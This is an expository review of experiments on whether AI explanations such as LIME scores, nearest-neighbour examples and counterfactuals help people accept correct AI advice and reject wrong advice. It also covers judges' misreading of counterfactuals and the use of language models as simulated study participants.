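Chen and colleagues recruited 26 people and split them evenly between two tasks. In the income task, people judged whether someone in 2018 US census data earned more than $50,000, based on nine facts such as age, occupation and weekly hours. In the biography task, they read an online biography and chose the person's profession from five options (psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor). The AI, a random forest in both tasks, was right on 80.8% of test cases for income and 75.4% for biographies.

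LIME scores appeared as a bar chart on the income task and as highlights in the text on the biography task, with red for words that supported the predicted profession and blue for words that supported another. The neighbour display showed the two most similar cases from the training data, each with the AI's prediction and the true answer. In the instructions, for example, the AI predicted that a 25-year-old pharmacy technician earned less than $50,000. The two similar cases were a 23-year-old pharmacy technician and a 25-year-old surgical technologist, and the AI had correctly predicted that both earned less than $50,000.

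After five practice cases with feedback, participants judged 16 cases alone. They then judged the same 16 in a new order with the AI's help, while thinking aloud. Eight of the cases came with LIME scores and eight with neighbours, and the AI was wrong on three in each set. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published counts of decisions.

| Task and help | Accuracy on all cases | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
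|---|---|---|---|
| Income, no AI | 61.1% | 73.1% | 41.0% |
| Income, LIME | 60.6% | 86.2% | 17.9% |
| Income, neighbours | 71.1% | 90.8% | 38.5% |
| Biographies, no AI | 60.0% | 67.7% | 47.4% |
| Biographies, LIME | 64.4% | 89.2% | 23.1% |
| Biographies, neighbours | 71.2% | 84.6% | 48.7% |

With LIME, people did much better than when working alone if the AI was right and much worse if it was wrong, so their overall accuracy changed little. With neighbours, they also did much better if the AI was right, but about as well as when working alone if it was wrong.

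On the income task, discrimination was 14 points without AI, 4 with LIME and 29 with neighbours. On the biography task, it was at least 12 points with LIME and at least 33 with neighbours. The accuracy figures give only a minimum here because someone who rejects a wrong prediction can still pick another wrong profession.

RSR was higher with neighbours than with LIME (50% against 43% for income, 75% against 41% for biographies), but RAIR was lower (67% against 71% for income, 58% against 72% for biographies). These ratios leave out cases in which the person's first answer and the AI's prediction are both wrong, and much of the benefit on the income task came from those cases. People corrected 6 of 21 with neighbours and 1 of 25 with LIME.

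People with neighbours were more accurate than the AI, which was right on 62.5% of the cases they saw. Chen and colleagues therefore report complementary performance on both tasks. This result depends on how many AI errors the study included. If the AI made errors at its normal rate, and people were as accurate as before on its correct predictions and on its wrong ones, people with neighbours would be 80.7% accurate on income and 75.8% on biographies. The AI alone scores 80.8% and 75.4%, so their advantage over it would disappear. People with LIME would score about 73% on both tasks, so neighbours would still be the better explanation.

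### How people came to override the AI

In Chen and colleagues' study, two of the researchers coded people's remarks without knowing which decisions were correct. The team identified three routes by which people came to override the AI. People could take more than one route on the same case, and the remarks can't show how much each contributed.

One reason people overrode the AI was a strong intuition about the outcome. One participant ignored its prediction about a truck driver, reasoning that drivers who haul private goods earn quite a lot. LIME seems to have weakened such intuitions. People more often said they were unsure when they saw LIME scores, and those who were unsure tended to defer to the AI. In 18 cases with LIME, people who had answered correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's wrong prediction. They said they had little intuition in eight of these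 cases and agreed with the explanation in six. In the other four, they disagreed with the explanation but still followed the AI.

Highlights may have weakened people's intuitions by drawing attention away from the text. One participant said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more. Another complained that highlights made them "think less", even when the highlighted words were uninformative. Neighbours appeared separately from the case, so people could read the case first and ignore the neighbours if they were already sure.

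People also used their intuition about features. Someone who believes that occupation matters more than age can object to a LIME chart that ranks age higher. But people sometimes objected to details that had little bearing on whether the prediction was right. One participant complained that "the weight for occupation is not high enough", although few people could say how high it should be. When a person's initial answer and the AI's prediction were both right, people switched to a wrong answer in six of 95 cases with LIME and in none of 88 cases with neighbours.

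With neighbours, people could instead ask whether the cases were really similar and what any differences implied. For one biography, the AI predicted that the subject was a teacher. The participant noticed that the biography and both neighbours mentioned "sophisticated" art venues. Both neighbours were professors, so the participant correctly rejected the AI's answer. Highlights on the same words would have shown that the words influenced the AI, but not which profession people with such biographies had.

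The third route was to notice signs that the AI was unreliable on a particular kind of case. One participant pointed out that the AI's predictions for the neighbours were "completely off from the actual income". The table combines the two tasks and shows how often people answered correctly, depending on how the AI had done on the two neighbours.

| AI's predictions for the neighbours | People right when the AI was right | People right when the AI was wrong |
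|---|---|---|
| Both right | 87 of 93 | 9 of 33 |
| One right, one wrong | 27 of 37 | 5 of 22 |
| Both wrong | No cases | 20 of 23 |

Whenever the AI had been wrong about both neighbours, it was also wrong about the case itself, and people nearly always got that case right. Some of these 23 cases were fairly easy, since people had got 15 right without help, but they also corrected seven of the eight they had first got wrong. On the AI's other errors, people shown neighbours were right 14 times out of 55 (25%), little better than 16 out of 78 (21%) for people shown LIME. Almost all of the advantage of neighbours over LIME in catching errors therefore came from those 23 cases.

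A single mistaken neighbour was not a useful warning. The AI was wrong in 22 of the 59 cases with one mistaken neighbour (37%), the same as its error rate on all the cases people saw. People tended to respond by comparing the cases more carefully, and sometimes followed the neighbour that seemed more similar.

The true labels alone do not explain the gain. Copying the nearest neighbour's label would have given 63% accuracy on income and 60% on biographies. Chen and colleagues conclude that people had to do some non-trivial reasoning to benefit from neighbours. However, participants scored 71% on the income task, and would have scored 75% with the simple rule of accepting every prediction unless the AI had been wrong about both neighbours. The rule comes from the same data it is tested on, so it might do less well on new cases.

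The LIME displays contained a warning too, but people rarely noticed it. Chen and colleagues counted a display as a sign of doubt if the scores for and against the prediction nearly cancelled out. By their counts, the AI was wrong in 41 of the 64 cases with such a display (64%) and in 37 of the other 144 (26%). Yet people gave the right answer in only 9 of those 41 cases. A balance of positive and negative bars is much harder to spot than a mistaken prediction next to a true label. Most of the participants had plenty of experience with machine learning, so the problem is probably not limited to beginners.

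Wang and Yin found neighbours less useful than feature attributions, but they showed only neighbours that the model had classified correctly, so their participants could never see this warning.

### How thinking aloud may have affected the results

None of the participants saw the AI's prediction without an explanation. Chen and colleagues write that LIME increased overreliance, but they compared people using LIME with people working alone. The experiment therefore supports neighbours over LIME, but it can't show whether either is better or worse than advice with no explanation.

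The comparison between neighbours and LIME rests on few decisions. When the AI was wrong, people shown neighbours answered correctly in 34 of 78 decisions, against 16 of 78 for people shown LIME, a difference of 23 percentage points. If the decisions were independent, the standard error would be about 7 points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. But each person made several of these decisions, so the true uncertainty is larger. Chen and colleagues report significance tests only against people working alone. In those tests, the overall gain from neighbours was significant for biographies (p = 0.04) but not for income (p = 0.07). They call their statistics exploratory and advise readers to focus on the trends.

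Some smaller differences mean very little. On the income task, accuracy was half a percentage point higher without AI than with LIME. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) still includes this difference in the human ranking it uses to test whether language models can stand in for participants.

The participants came from Twitter and the message boards of a large technology company. Nearly three-quarters had graduate degrees, and about the same share had often used machine learning or considered themselves experts in it. People without this background might not realise that a model's mistakes on similar cases are a reason to doubt its prediction.

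Chen and colleagues expect neighbours to be especially helpful for people who know little about a task, because noticing that the AI was wrong about similar cases takes no special knowledge. As evidence, they report that the five people who did worst alone improved from 43.8% to 52.5% when shown neighbours. But people selected for low scores tend to do better the next time even without help, because their first scores were partly bad luck. These five would also have scored higher, at 62.5%, by accepting every prediction.

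Thinking aloud may itself have improved people's decisions. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* (Double and Birney, 2019) describes a meta-analysis of 94 studies. Voicing one's thoughts did not change performance on average, but people did better when researchers asked them to explain their thinking. Chen and colleagues told participants that they were especially interested in the reasoning behind their guesses, and a moderator prompted anyone who went quiet. This is closer to asking for explanations than to letting people talk. The participants also thought aloud only when they had the AI's help, so the comparison with working alone may make both types of AI explanation look better than they are.

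The comparison between neighbours and LIME is safer, because people thought aloud with both. But neighbours may benefit more from careful attention, since people have to compare three cases and notice which labels disagree, which they might not bother to do in ordinary use. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* reports that participants in an online experiment spent surprisingly little time on feature attributions, and in some cases clearly had not looked at them in detail.

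A controlled experiment could test the reasons that a think-aloud study suggests. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) first used a think-aloud study of people answering factual questions with ChatGPT to identify explanations, sources and inconsistencies as features likely to affect reliance. It then varied all three in the experiment described earlier. A similar experiment on nearest neighbours could show everyone the same neighbours and true labels, but hide the AI's predictions for those neighbours from a random half of the participants. If the mistaken predictions alert people to errors, the neighbours should help that half much less.

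### Judges and hypothetical defendants

*If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* reports think-aloud sessions with eight sitting judges from two US states. They had an average of 16 years' experience and worked in districts that use the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that helps judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. It uses nine facts about a defendant's age, current charge and record to score the risk of a new arrest and the risk of a missed court date, each from 1 to 6. Local rules then turn these scores into a recommendation, which in this study was one of six options from A (release without conditions) to F (no release).

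The judges considered invented defendants based on real cases from a county in Iowa. They chose release conditions after seeing the tool's recommendation, then saw a list of counterfactuals and could revise their choice. The list gave every change to a single fact that would have altered the recommendation. One defendant was at least 23 and had two or more recent missed court dates, and the tool recommended option D, which included a meeting every two weeks. If the defendant had missed only one date, the tool would have recommended B, with one phone call a month. If the defendant had been 21 or 22, it would have recommended E, with electronic monitoring or home detention.

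All eight judges at first mistook the hypothetical changes in the counterfactuals for new facts about the defendant. When a counterfactual reduced the number of missed court dates from two to one, a judge said, "I see that he's only got one failure to appear." Others wanted to know more about a pending charge that did not exist. Lists that included both milder and stricter recommendations were especially confusing, and one judge asked, "Is he the less one or is he the more one?" In a real court, a judge who made this mistake could detain someone because of a hypothetical conviction.

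The judges had already passed a comprehension test of three questions about how a given change would affect the recommendation. According to the appendix of *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?*, all of them answered two of the questions easily, and half needed a second attempt at the other. A judge could read the answer off the display and still believe, when deciding a case, that the change had really happened.

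After the first four sessions, the researchers added a live lesson for the remaining four judges on what a counterfactual was and how they might use one. For example, if a defendant had a good excuse for missing a court date, the judge could look up what the tool would have recommended without the missed date. Nearly all of these judges could explain counterfactuals back to the researchers, but they still misread them when working through the cases.

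Once the researchers made clear that the changes were hypothetical, the judges generally stopped considering them and kept their original decisions. One asked the question that became the paper's title. Another said they would be "even more firmly convinced" that they had been right.

One judge did describe a use for counterfactuals. If a single change moved the recommendation by several steps, the judge would wonder about "the underlying math" and ask why the tool was so sensitive. The researchers had hoped for this kind of scepticism. But the judge also said a large jump would raise the concern that the original recommendation was too lenient. Sensitivity alone is not evidence of this, since an unstable recommendation could just as easily be too strict.

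The researchers suggest that legal training caused the difficulty. Judges often consider whether a harm would have happened if someone had acted differently. The counterfactuals instead described what a model would have recommended for someone with a different past, and defendants can't change their past. Another likely reason is that some judges gave the tool little weight. One said they "pretty much disregarded the risk scores", and several cared more about the alleged offence. A judge who doesn't rely on a recommendation has little reason to study what would change it. But this can't be the whole explanation, because other judges said they followed the tool in clear cases or for consistency.

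People who don't work in law can use counterfactuals as the lesson suggested. The participant in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment did so by adjusting ratings for defendants close to an age cut-off. The judges' mistake may therefore depend on their profession, this particular display, or both.

Professionals may also use only part of a recommendation. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023) describes a think-aloud study of 24 intensive-care clinicians who received AI recommendations for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Some ignored the recommendation in every decision, while others followed or adjusted parts of it. Explanations made the AI seem more useful to the clinicians and made them more confident in their own decisions. But a clinician can become more confident without making a better decision, like the judge who felt more convinced after dismissing the counterfactuals.

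The judges saw only counterfactuals, so the study can't show whether they would have made better use of feature scores or similar past defendants. Similar defendants might have suited the judges, who are used to working with precedents, or the judges might have objected that these were not the defendant in front of them. The study also can't show whether ignoring the counterfactuals led to worse decisions, because the defendants were invented and had no real outcomes.

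Eight judges are still enough to suggest that the misreading is common with this display. If only 70% of judges were prone to it, the chance that all eight would make the mistake would be about 6%. This calculation assumes the eight were typical, but the researchers recruited them directly and through referrals rather than at random.

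## Whether understanding, preference or simulated users predict reliance

The judges who misread counterfactuals had just passed a test of whether they understood them. Many comparisons of explanation types rank them only by how well people can guess the AI's output or by which explanation people like, because both are easier to measure than the quality of decisions. Some researchers now also use language models in place of human participants. These rankings are useful for choosing an explanation for AI advice only if the top-ranked explanations also help people accept correct advice and reject wrong advice. In the few experiments where this can be checked, the top-ranked explanations often don't help people do so.

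### The same explanations for guessing and for deciding

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports the most direct check. The researchers showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate. A simulated AI answered the same question and was right 75% of the time. For half of the plates, people saw four photographs of meals the AI treated as similar, and for the other half they saw a list of the main ingredients it had recognised. The researchers call the photographs "inductive" explanations, because people have to work out the pattern themselves, and the lists "deductive" ones.

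In one experiment, 183 people were told the true fat content and guessed what the AI would answer. In the other, 65 people saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation and gave their own answer. The acceptance rates for wrong advice in the table are calculated from people's accuracy, which is possible because each question had only two answers.

| | Example photographs | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
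| **Guessing the AI's answer** | | |
| Correct guesses | 64% | 64% |
| Correct guesses when the AI's explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| **Deciding with the AI's advice** | | |
| Correct advice accepted | 78% | 81% |
| Wrong advice accepted | 37% | 52% |
| Discrimination | 41 points | 29 points |
| Average trust, out of 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
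| Preferred by | 37% | 63% |

People guessed the AI's answers equally well with both explanations, but not very well with either. They knew the true fat content, so they could have scored 75% by assuming the AI was always right. From this experiment alone, a researcher would have judged the two explanations equally informative and recommended the photographs, which people liked and trusted more. But people who had to make decisions liked and trusted the ingredient lists more, even though they accepted significantly more wrong advice with them.

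Buçinca and colleagues also report that the effect of explanation type on accuracy depended on whether the advice was correct, a significant interaction. The interaction alone doesn't show better discrimination, because accepting less advice overall also makes people more accurate when the advice is wrong and less accurate when it is right. Better evidence is that photographs lowered acceptance of wrong advice by 15 points and of correct advice by only 3. If all the decisions were independent, this 12-point gain in discrimination would have a standard error of about 6 points. The researchers repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

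The experiment doesn't show whether photographs help people spot wrong advice better than no explanation does. Another 19 people saw only the recommendation and were right on 68% of plates, compared with 74% for people who saw explanations. But the 68% isn't broken down by whether the advice was correct, so it is compatible with discrimination anywhere between −9 and +57 points. People with explanations may have done better only because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right.

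The photographs probably helped because they made the AI's mistakes visible. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a person could notice this by comparing the plate with the photographs. An ingredient list can reveal the same mistake, but only if someone checks each item against the plate. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found this too much work and followed the recommendation instead. People did rate the lists as more mentally demanding in the guessing experiment, where they had to study the explanations to answer. The researchers didn't measure effort in the decision experiment, so their account is still a guess.

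When 11 other people did the decision task while thinking aloud, their opinions resembled those from the guessing experiment. Eight preferred the photographs and nine said they trusted them more. Buçinca and colleagues think that talking about the explanations made people pay more attention to them. But the 11 were mostly graduate students and the other participants were online workers, so differences between the two groups could also explain the result. It is still a reason to be cautious about the think-aloud study by Chen and colleagues, although examples reduced overreliance in the nutrition experiment even when nobody was thinking aloud.

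### Predicting a model's output

Tests that ask people to guess a model's prediction can easily overstate how much an explanation helps. A LIME display, for example, may show the model's predicted probability, which gives away the prediction. People can also score well by guessing the true answer if the model is usually right. To avoid both problems, Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, used equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions and compared people's guesses before and after they saw explanations.

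In one test, people studied 16 cases with the model's predictions and then guessed its predictions for new cases. They then studied the same 16 cases with explanations and guessed again. In the other test, people saw a case and the model's prediction, and guessed what the model would predict if some details of the case changed. The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics. The models were small neural networks that predicted whether a film review was positive or whether someone earned more than $50,000.

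Hase and Bansal tested LIME scores, anchor rules, prototypes and "decision boundary" explanations. The last type is a kind of counterfactual, because it changes a case step by step until the prediction reverses. A fifth group saw all four types together. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to people's accuracy at guessing the model's predictions. The first two columns combine both tests, and the next two combine both kinds of data.

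| Explanation | Income data | Film reviews | New cases | Altered cases | Rating on income data, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 | +1.0 | +5.7 | +5.3 | 5.4 |
| Anchor rule | +5.0 | +1.7 | +0.9 | +5.7 | 5.0 |
| Prototype | +1.7 | +3.7 | −2.6 | +9.5 | 4.2 |
| Decision boundary | +5.3 | −1.9 | −0.9 | +2.5 | 4.6 |
| All four | +0.3 | +3.8 | −2.1 | +7.4 | 5.1 |

Only two of these gains were significant: LIME's on income data and the prototypes' on altered cases. With 20 comparisons, about one significant result would be expected by chance. Most of the gains have a margin of error of around 10 points, so the table can't establish a ranking. The prototypes also explained a different model from the other methods, because a prototype network makes its own predictions.

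One film review shows why a true explanation may not help people guess a model's prediction. The model judged "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" to be positive, and the anchor rule was that the review contained the word "bittersweet". The altered review used "teary" instead, so the rule no longer applied and gave no indication of what the model would predict.

People's ratings of the explanations were no better as a guide. People rated how well each explanation showed why the model had made its prediction. On the income data, they gave prototypes the lowest average rating, although prototypes had the clearest benefit on altered cases. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that people guessed better after seeing an explanation they rated highly. On the income data, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.6 and +5.3 points.

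Other studies used LIME and anchors for decisions about income, whereas this experiment never asked people to judge whether a prediction was right. LIME improved guessing the most in this experiment, yet people who saw LIME scores in Chen and colleagues' study were right on only 18% of the cases that the AI got wrong. Alufaisan and colleagues chose anchors because anchors had done well in an earlier guessing test, but the rules made no detectable difference to how well people told right advice from wrong. That earlier test let people skip cases they were unsure about, which favours rules that cover few cases. Hase and Bansal made people guess every time and found no significant benefit from anchors. The studies used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

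More basically, being able to guess an AI's output may not help people decide whether to accept it, because they can already see the output when they decide. A judge who had memorised the formula of the invented reoffending model could predict its output for every defendant. But the formula would help the judge catch an error only if the judge also knew enough about the world to see, for example, that it gives too much weight to old offences. Consistent with this, Casolin and colleagues found in the bird experiment that examples helped people guess a mistaken AI's prediction but also made them accept more wrong advice. Conversely, interval counterfactuals made people leave more house prices to the AI without making them better at guessing its prices.

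Researchers still use guessing tests on newer systems. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) applies the altered-case test to language models' explanations of their own answers, with 28 student volunteers.

### Questionnaire scores and stated preferences

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, collected questionnaire scores and decisions from the same people. The 286 participants answered common-sense multiple-choice questions, such as which drink a man would choose to calm down after a stressful commute. A virtual robot suggested one of the four answers. In the main part of the experiment, it was right on nine questions and wrong on five.

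Each person saw one of seven kinds of explanation or none. The researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and when the robot was wrong, they wrote one that supported its wrong answer. The counterfactual explanation gave the second most likely answer and described how the story would have to change for it to be the best. At the end, people filled in a 30-item questionnaire about how understandable and useful the explanations were.

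| Explanation | Average questionnaire score, out of 210 |
|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 177 |
| Three similar cases | 172 |
| Sentence naming the most relevant feature | 170 |
| Scores for each feature | 167 |
| Share of experts who chose the answer | 166 |
| Decision tree | 164 |
| None | 158 |
| Probability of each answer | 145 |

In people's ratings, counterfactuals were the only type of explanation that scored significantly higher than no explanation, and the table of probabilities scored significantly lower than every other type. Silva and colleagues describe their results as highlighting the benefits of counterfactuals, but those benefits were in the ratings. The type of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people accepted either correct or wrong suggestions.

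With about 36 people per group and five wrong suggestions each, the experiment could easily have missed a 10-point difference in how often people accepted wrong advice. It shows that explanations can get clearly different ratings without a detectable difference in reliance, but not that they were equally good for decisions.

People who gave higher ratings also tended to answer slightly more questions correctly, but the correlation was 0.15, which accounts for only about 2% of the variance in accuracy between people. This correlation compares people, so it does not show whether the types of explanation with higher ratings also led to more correct answers. People who found the questions easy may also have found the explanations easier to follow, in which case a better-liked explanation would not have made anyone more accurate.

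Even whether people said they agreed with a particular suggestion did not reliably match whether they followed it. Silva and colleagues asked people after each suggestion whether they agreed with it. When the suggestion was wrong, people with decision trees agreed slightly on average, while people with feature scores disagreed slightly, a significant difference. But the groups did not differ significantly in how often they accepted wrong suggestions. The researchers conclude that people may follow an AI's advice even when they disagree with it, though they treat this as tentative because it rests on a single question.

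In the largest survey of preferences, people mostly preferred examples. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, showed 455 people the predictions of neural networks, each with two explanations, and collected 4,970 choices of the better explanation. The examples were the training cases that the network represented most similarly to the case being explained, and the alternatives included LIME, SHAP, anchors and two kinds of heatmap. When examples were an option, people chose them 90% of the time for images, 85% for heart recordings and 71% for spoken words. For short texts, people preferred LIME's highlighted words, choosing them 70% of the time.

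Participants never had to decide whether to follow a prediction, so these percentages are not evidence about reliance. This is clearest for the heart recordings, which Jeyakumar and colleagues recognised that ordinary people probably couldn't read. They therefore told participants the correct diagnosis in the attention-check questions. When people can't judge the recordings themselves, a strong preference for an explanation probably reflects how familiar or clear it looks. A row of similar recordings may look convincing whether or not the diagnosis is right.

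Preferences also vary between studies. Casolin and colleagues point out that Chen and colleagues' participants often said feature scores were easier to use and interpret, but made more accurate decisions with examples. In both that study and the nutrition experiment, people caught fewer errors with the explanation they liked.

### Language models as simulated participants

Because opinions and guesses may be poor substitutes for decisions, researchers have tried simulating the decisions with language models. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, used seven models in place of the participants in an experiment on counterfactual and causal explanations. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, though some did better than others. In 2026, Kenny and colleagues extended the idea to 14 models and five earlier studies, including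 the income task from Chen and colleagues' think-aloud study.

For the income task, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a participant with some technical knowledge of machine learning. It gave five people from the census data with their true income labels, as practice, and then described a new person. Each model judged every case under three conditions:

- without any AI advice
- with the AI's prediction and LIME scores, written out as numbers
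- with the AI's prediction and two nearest neighbours, including their true labels and the AI's predictions for them

The original cases were not available, so Kenny and colleagues rebuilt the task with a new random forest and chose cases on which the forest was right about 62.5% of the time, as in the human study. Each model answered 416 cases per condition, in 26 sets of 16 to match the 26 human participants.

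The human ranking to be reproduced ordered the conditions by accuracy, with nearest neighbours first, no AI second and LIME last. Kenny and colleagues measured agreement with this ranking using Spearman's correlation. With three conditions, the correlation is 1 if the order is the same, 0.5 if two adjacent conditions are swapped, and negative if the order is further off.

GPT-5 mini, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 3.2 reproduced the human order exactly. One other model had a correlation of 0.87 with the human order, and the remaining nine had a correlation of 0.5. All 14 models agreed with the human participants that nearest neighbours led to higher accuracy than LIME, since any correlation of 0.5 or more requires that order. For six models, however, the range of uncertainty included negative correlations.

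The exact order matters less than this agreement, because the half-point human difference between no AI and LIME was probably chance.

A separate test was based on a human experiment that used explanations for teaching. People learned how factors such as drinks and body weight affect blood alcohol, and were then tested on new cases. They scored 63.6% after counterfactual explanations, 61.4% after causal ones and 59.0% in the control group. Eight of the 14 models reproduced this order exactly, and 13 correlated positively with it. But the test measured learning rather than reliance, because there was no AI advice to accept or reject.

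The simulated version also gave the counterfactual condition an advantage. Kenny and colleagues replaced the blood-alcohol task with an artificial one, in case the models had already learned the formula. The control condition contained five labelled examples, and the counterfactual condition added an altered version of each with the opposite label. A model could do better in the counterfactual condition just because it had ten labelled examples to learn from instead of five.

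### What agreement on a ranking leaves open

Kenny and colleagues ranked the conditions in the income task by overall accuracy, which can rise even if people get no better at telling correct predictions from wrong ones. Suppose a simulated participant accepts 90% of correct predictions and 80% of wrong ones with neighbours, and 80% and 70% with LIME. If the AI is right 62.5% of the time, the participant would score 63.8% with neighbours and 61.3% with LIME. If it scored 62% without AI, it would match the human ranking perfectly. But the gap between its acceptance of correct and wrong predictions would be 10 points with both explanations, whereas the human participants' gap was 29 points with neighbours and 4 with LIME. Comparing acceptance of correct and wrong predictions separately would better test whether the models behave like people.

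Like the human study, the simulation had no condition that gave advice without an explanation. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that comparisons with the control condition therefore combine the effects of the advice and the explanation.

Simulated participants may also be least realistic in how much attention they give to explanations. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people accepted wrong advice with ingredient lists because they didn't make the effort to check the lists. A language model receives the whole explanation in its prompt, and Kenny and colleagues told the models to reason step by step. This resembles a think-aloud session more than ordinary work, so the models may have matched Chen and colleagues' participants partly because those people were thinking aloud too.

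Asking a model more times does not solve these problems. With 100 answers per condition, Kenny and colleagues recovered an average of 93% of the pairwise orderings in the model's own full results. That figure measures how stable the model's ranking is, not how closely it matches a human ranking. Repeated answers from one model also don't reproduce the differences between people, such as the clinicians in the ultrasound experiment who reacted to the same explanations in opposite ways.

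Success on one task is also weak evidence of success on another. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the human rankings exactly for income decisions and teaching. But on a task in which healthcare professionals had used explanations to improve a diabetes classifier, both models' rankings had a correlation of −0.5 with the human one. A researcher testing a new type of explanation would have no human ranking to check against, so they could not tell whether the models' ranking was accurate.

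Across the studies, simulations matched the human results more often when the difference between the human averages was large. They are least dependable when the difference is only a few points, as many of the differences in reliance between explanation types are. Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulations alongside human studies, for instance to choose which explanations to test on people first.

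## Theories and pooled results on why the studies disagree

The same type of explanation has helped people in one experiment and misled them in another. Nearest neighbours made people better at judging labels for everyday objects, but apparently not for dog breeds. Researchers have tried to explain such differences by whether people can check the AI's answer, how much effort checking takes, and what people already know about the task.

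### Whether people can check the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer. In its main example, an AI says that a maze has a way through. A person would have to solve the maze to check this, but if the AI also draws the path, they only have to see whether it crosses a wall. This check can't prove the AI wrong, because another path may exist even if the drawn one crosses a wall.

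On this account, the type of explanation matters less than how it relates to the question. A highlighted phrase in a trusted encyclopaedia can be enough to confirm where Einstein was born, but highlighting a reviewer's praise for a film's special effects doesn't show whether the review is positive, because the reviewer may have hated everything else.

Feature attributions usually have the second problem. If the AI is wrong for a plausible reason, the attribution makes the mistake look sensible. A person may also reject a correct answer after noticing that the AI reached it for a bad reason.

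Fok and Weld classify 29 tasks from published studies by whether the explanations allowed verification. They judge that the explanations did in five tasks, and people and AI achieved complementary performance on all five. On the other 24 tasks, people and AI achieved complementary performance on only three, and on those three they also achieved it without the explanations.

This pattern is less conclusive than it looks, because Fok and Weld made their classification after the results were public, and because complementary performance is very hard to reach when the AI is much more accurate than people. The table also can't be used to compare explanation types. It lists Alufaisan and colleagues' anchor rules as feature importance, and does the same with Wang and Yin's experiments, which also tested neighbours and counterfactuals.

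The account does fit the image experiments, in which neighbours seemed to help only when people could see how the AI's answer differed from the truth. It also suggests why all explanation types have had modest results on recidivism. Suppose 100 defendants have the same profile and 70 of them reoffend. The AI predicts reoffending for all 100, so it is right 70 times and wrong 30 times. A judge who sees only the profile and an explanation will, on average, do no better than chance at telling the right predictions from the wrong ones.

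Fok and Weld conclude that grading reliance by outcomes is unfair. They prefer to call reliance appropriate if the person follows whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgment or the AI's. Accepting all 100 predictions would then be appropriate, although the usual definition counts 30 of those decisions as overreliance. Their definition is fairer to the person but harder to apply, since researchers would have to estimate both the person's and the AI's accuracy on that kind of case.

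Some results fit the verification account less well. The insulin rules stated a threshold that people could have checked, but they did not significantly improve accuracy. And neighbours helped in the income study, although one person's income can't verify another's. Fok and Weld allow for degrees of verification, which accommodates the income result. But this makes the account hard to refute, because one can say that any explanation that helps allowed some verification.

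### What checking costs

People may also decide that a check isn't worth the effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. The researchers tested this with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits from a maze and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, its path went through a wall.

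In the first study, 170 people saw only the suggested exit and another 170 also saw the path highlighted on the maze. The path reduced overreliance on mazes of 50 by 50 squares but made no clear difference on those of 10 by 10 or 25 by 25. Vasconcelos and colleagues reason that a small maze takes about as much effort to solve as to check, so the path saves little work. A large maze takes much longer to solve, but a highlighted path is still fairly easy to follow.

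Further studies changed the difficulty of the explanation and the reward:

| Change | Overreliance |
|---|---|
| Written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a highlighted path | Higher, and about the same as with no explanation |
| A path that stops where it would cross a wall | Lower than with no explanation |
| A path that turns blue after crossing a wall | 0% |
| A bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of one cent | Lower |

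Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the two altered paths in an exploratory study with only 31 people, whom they compared with participants from the earlier studies. In a last study, 76 people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation. They gave up more for highlighted paths than for written directions, and more on medium mazes than on small ones.

On the largest mazes, highlighted paths also raised accuracy. Greater scepticism alone can't explain this, because the AI was right 80% of the time, so rejecting more of its suggestions indiscriminately would have lowered accuracy. People must have become better at telling correct suggestions from wrong ones.

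However, every wrong suggestion came with a visible error and no correct suggestion did. None of the explanation types compared here guarantees such a difference. Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that people can't necessarily tell from SHAP scores and contrastive examples whether a prediction is true.

For those types, the effort account predicts that people will catch more errors when the warning is easier to see. Two studies fit this prediction. In the nutrition experiment, people accepted less wrong advice with photographs than with ingredient lists. In the think-aloud study, people noticed a mistaken prediction beside a true label far more often than they noticed a near-balance of positive and negative bars.

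Counterfactuals fit less well. Cau and Spano's participants found them harder to understand than feature attributions, and Lee and Chew's participants took longer with them, yet in both experiments people seemed to accept wrong advice less often. Perhaps a demanding explanation slows people down and makes them think, though the written maze directions were also demanding and brought no such benefit.

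Effort can't fully explain why the studies disagree either. In the loan experiment by He and colleagues, people who questioned a GPT-4 assistant spent nearly three times as long as people given only the advice, yet they accepted more wrong advice. Nothing they could ask the assistant would have shown whether a borrower was going to repay.

### What people already know about the task

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), a different team from the one that ran the think-aloud study, give a third account in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*. They distinguish between understanding what a model predicts, understanding what the true answer is, and recognising when the two differ. Most explanation methods use only the model and the case, so if a person can already see the case and the prediction, the explanation adds information about the model but none about the true answer.

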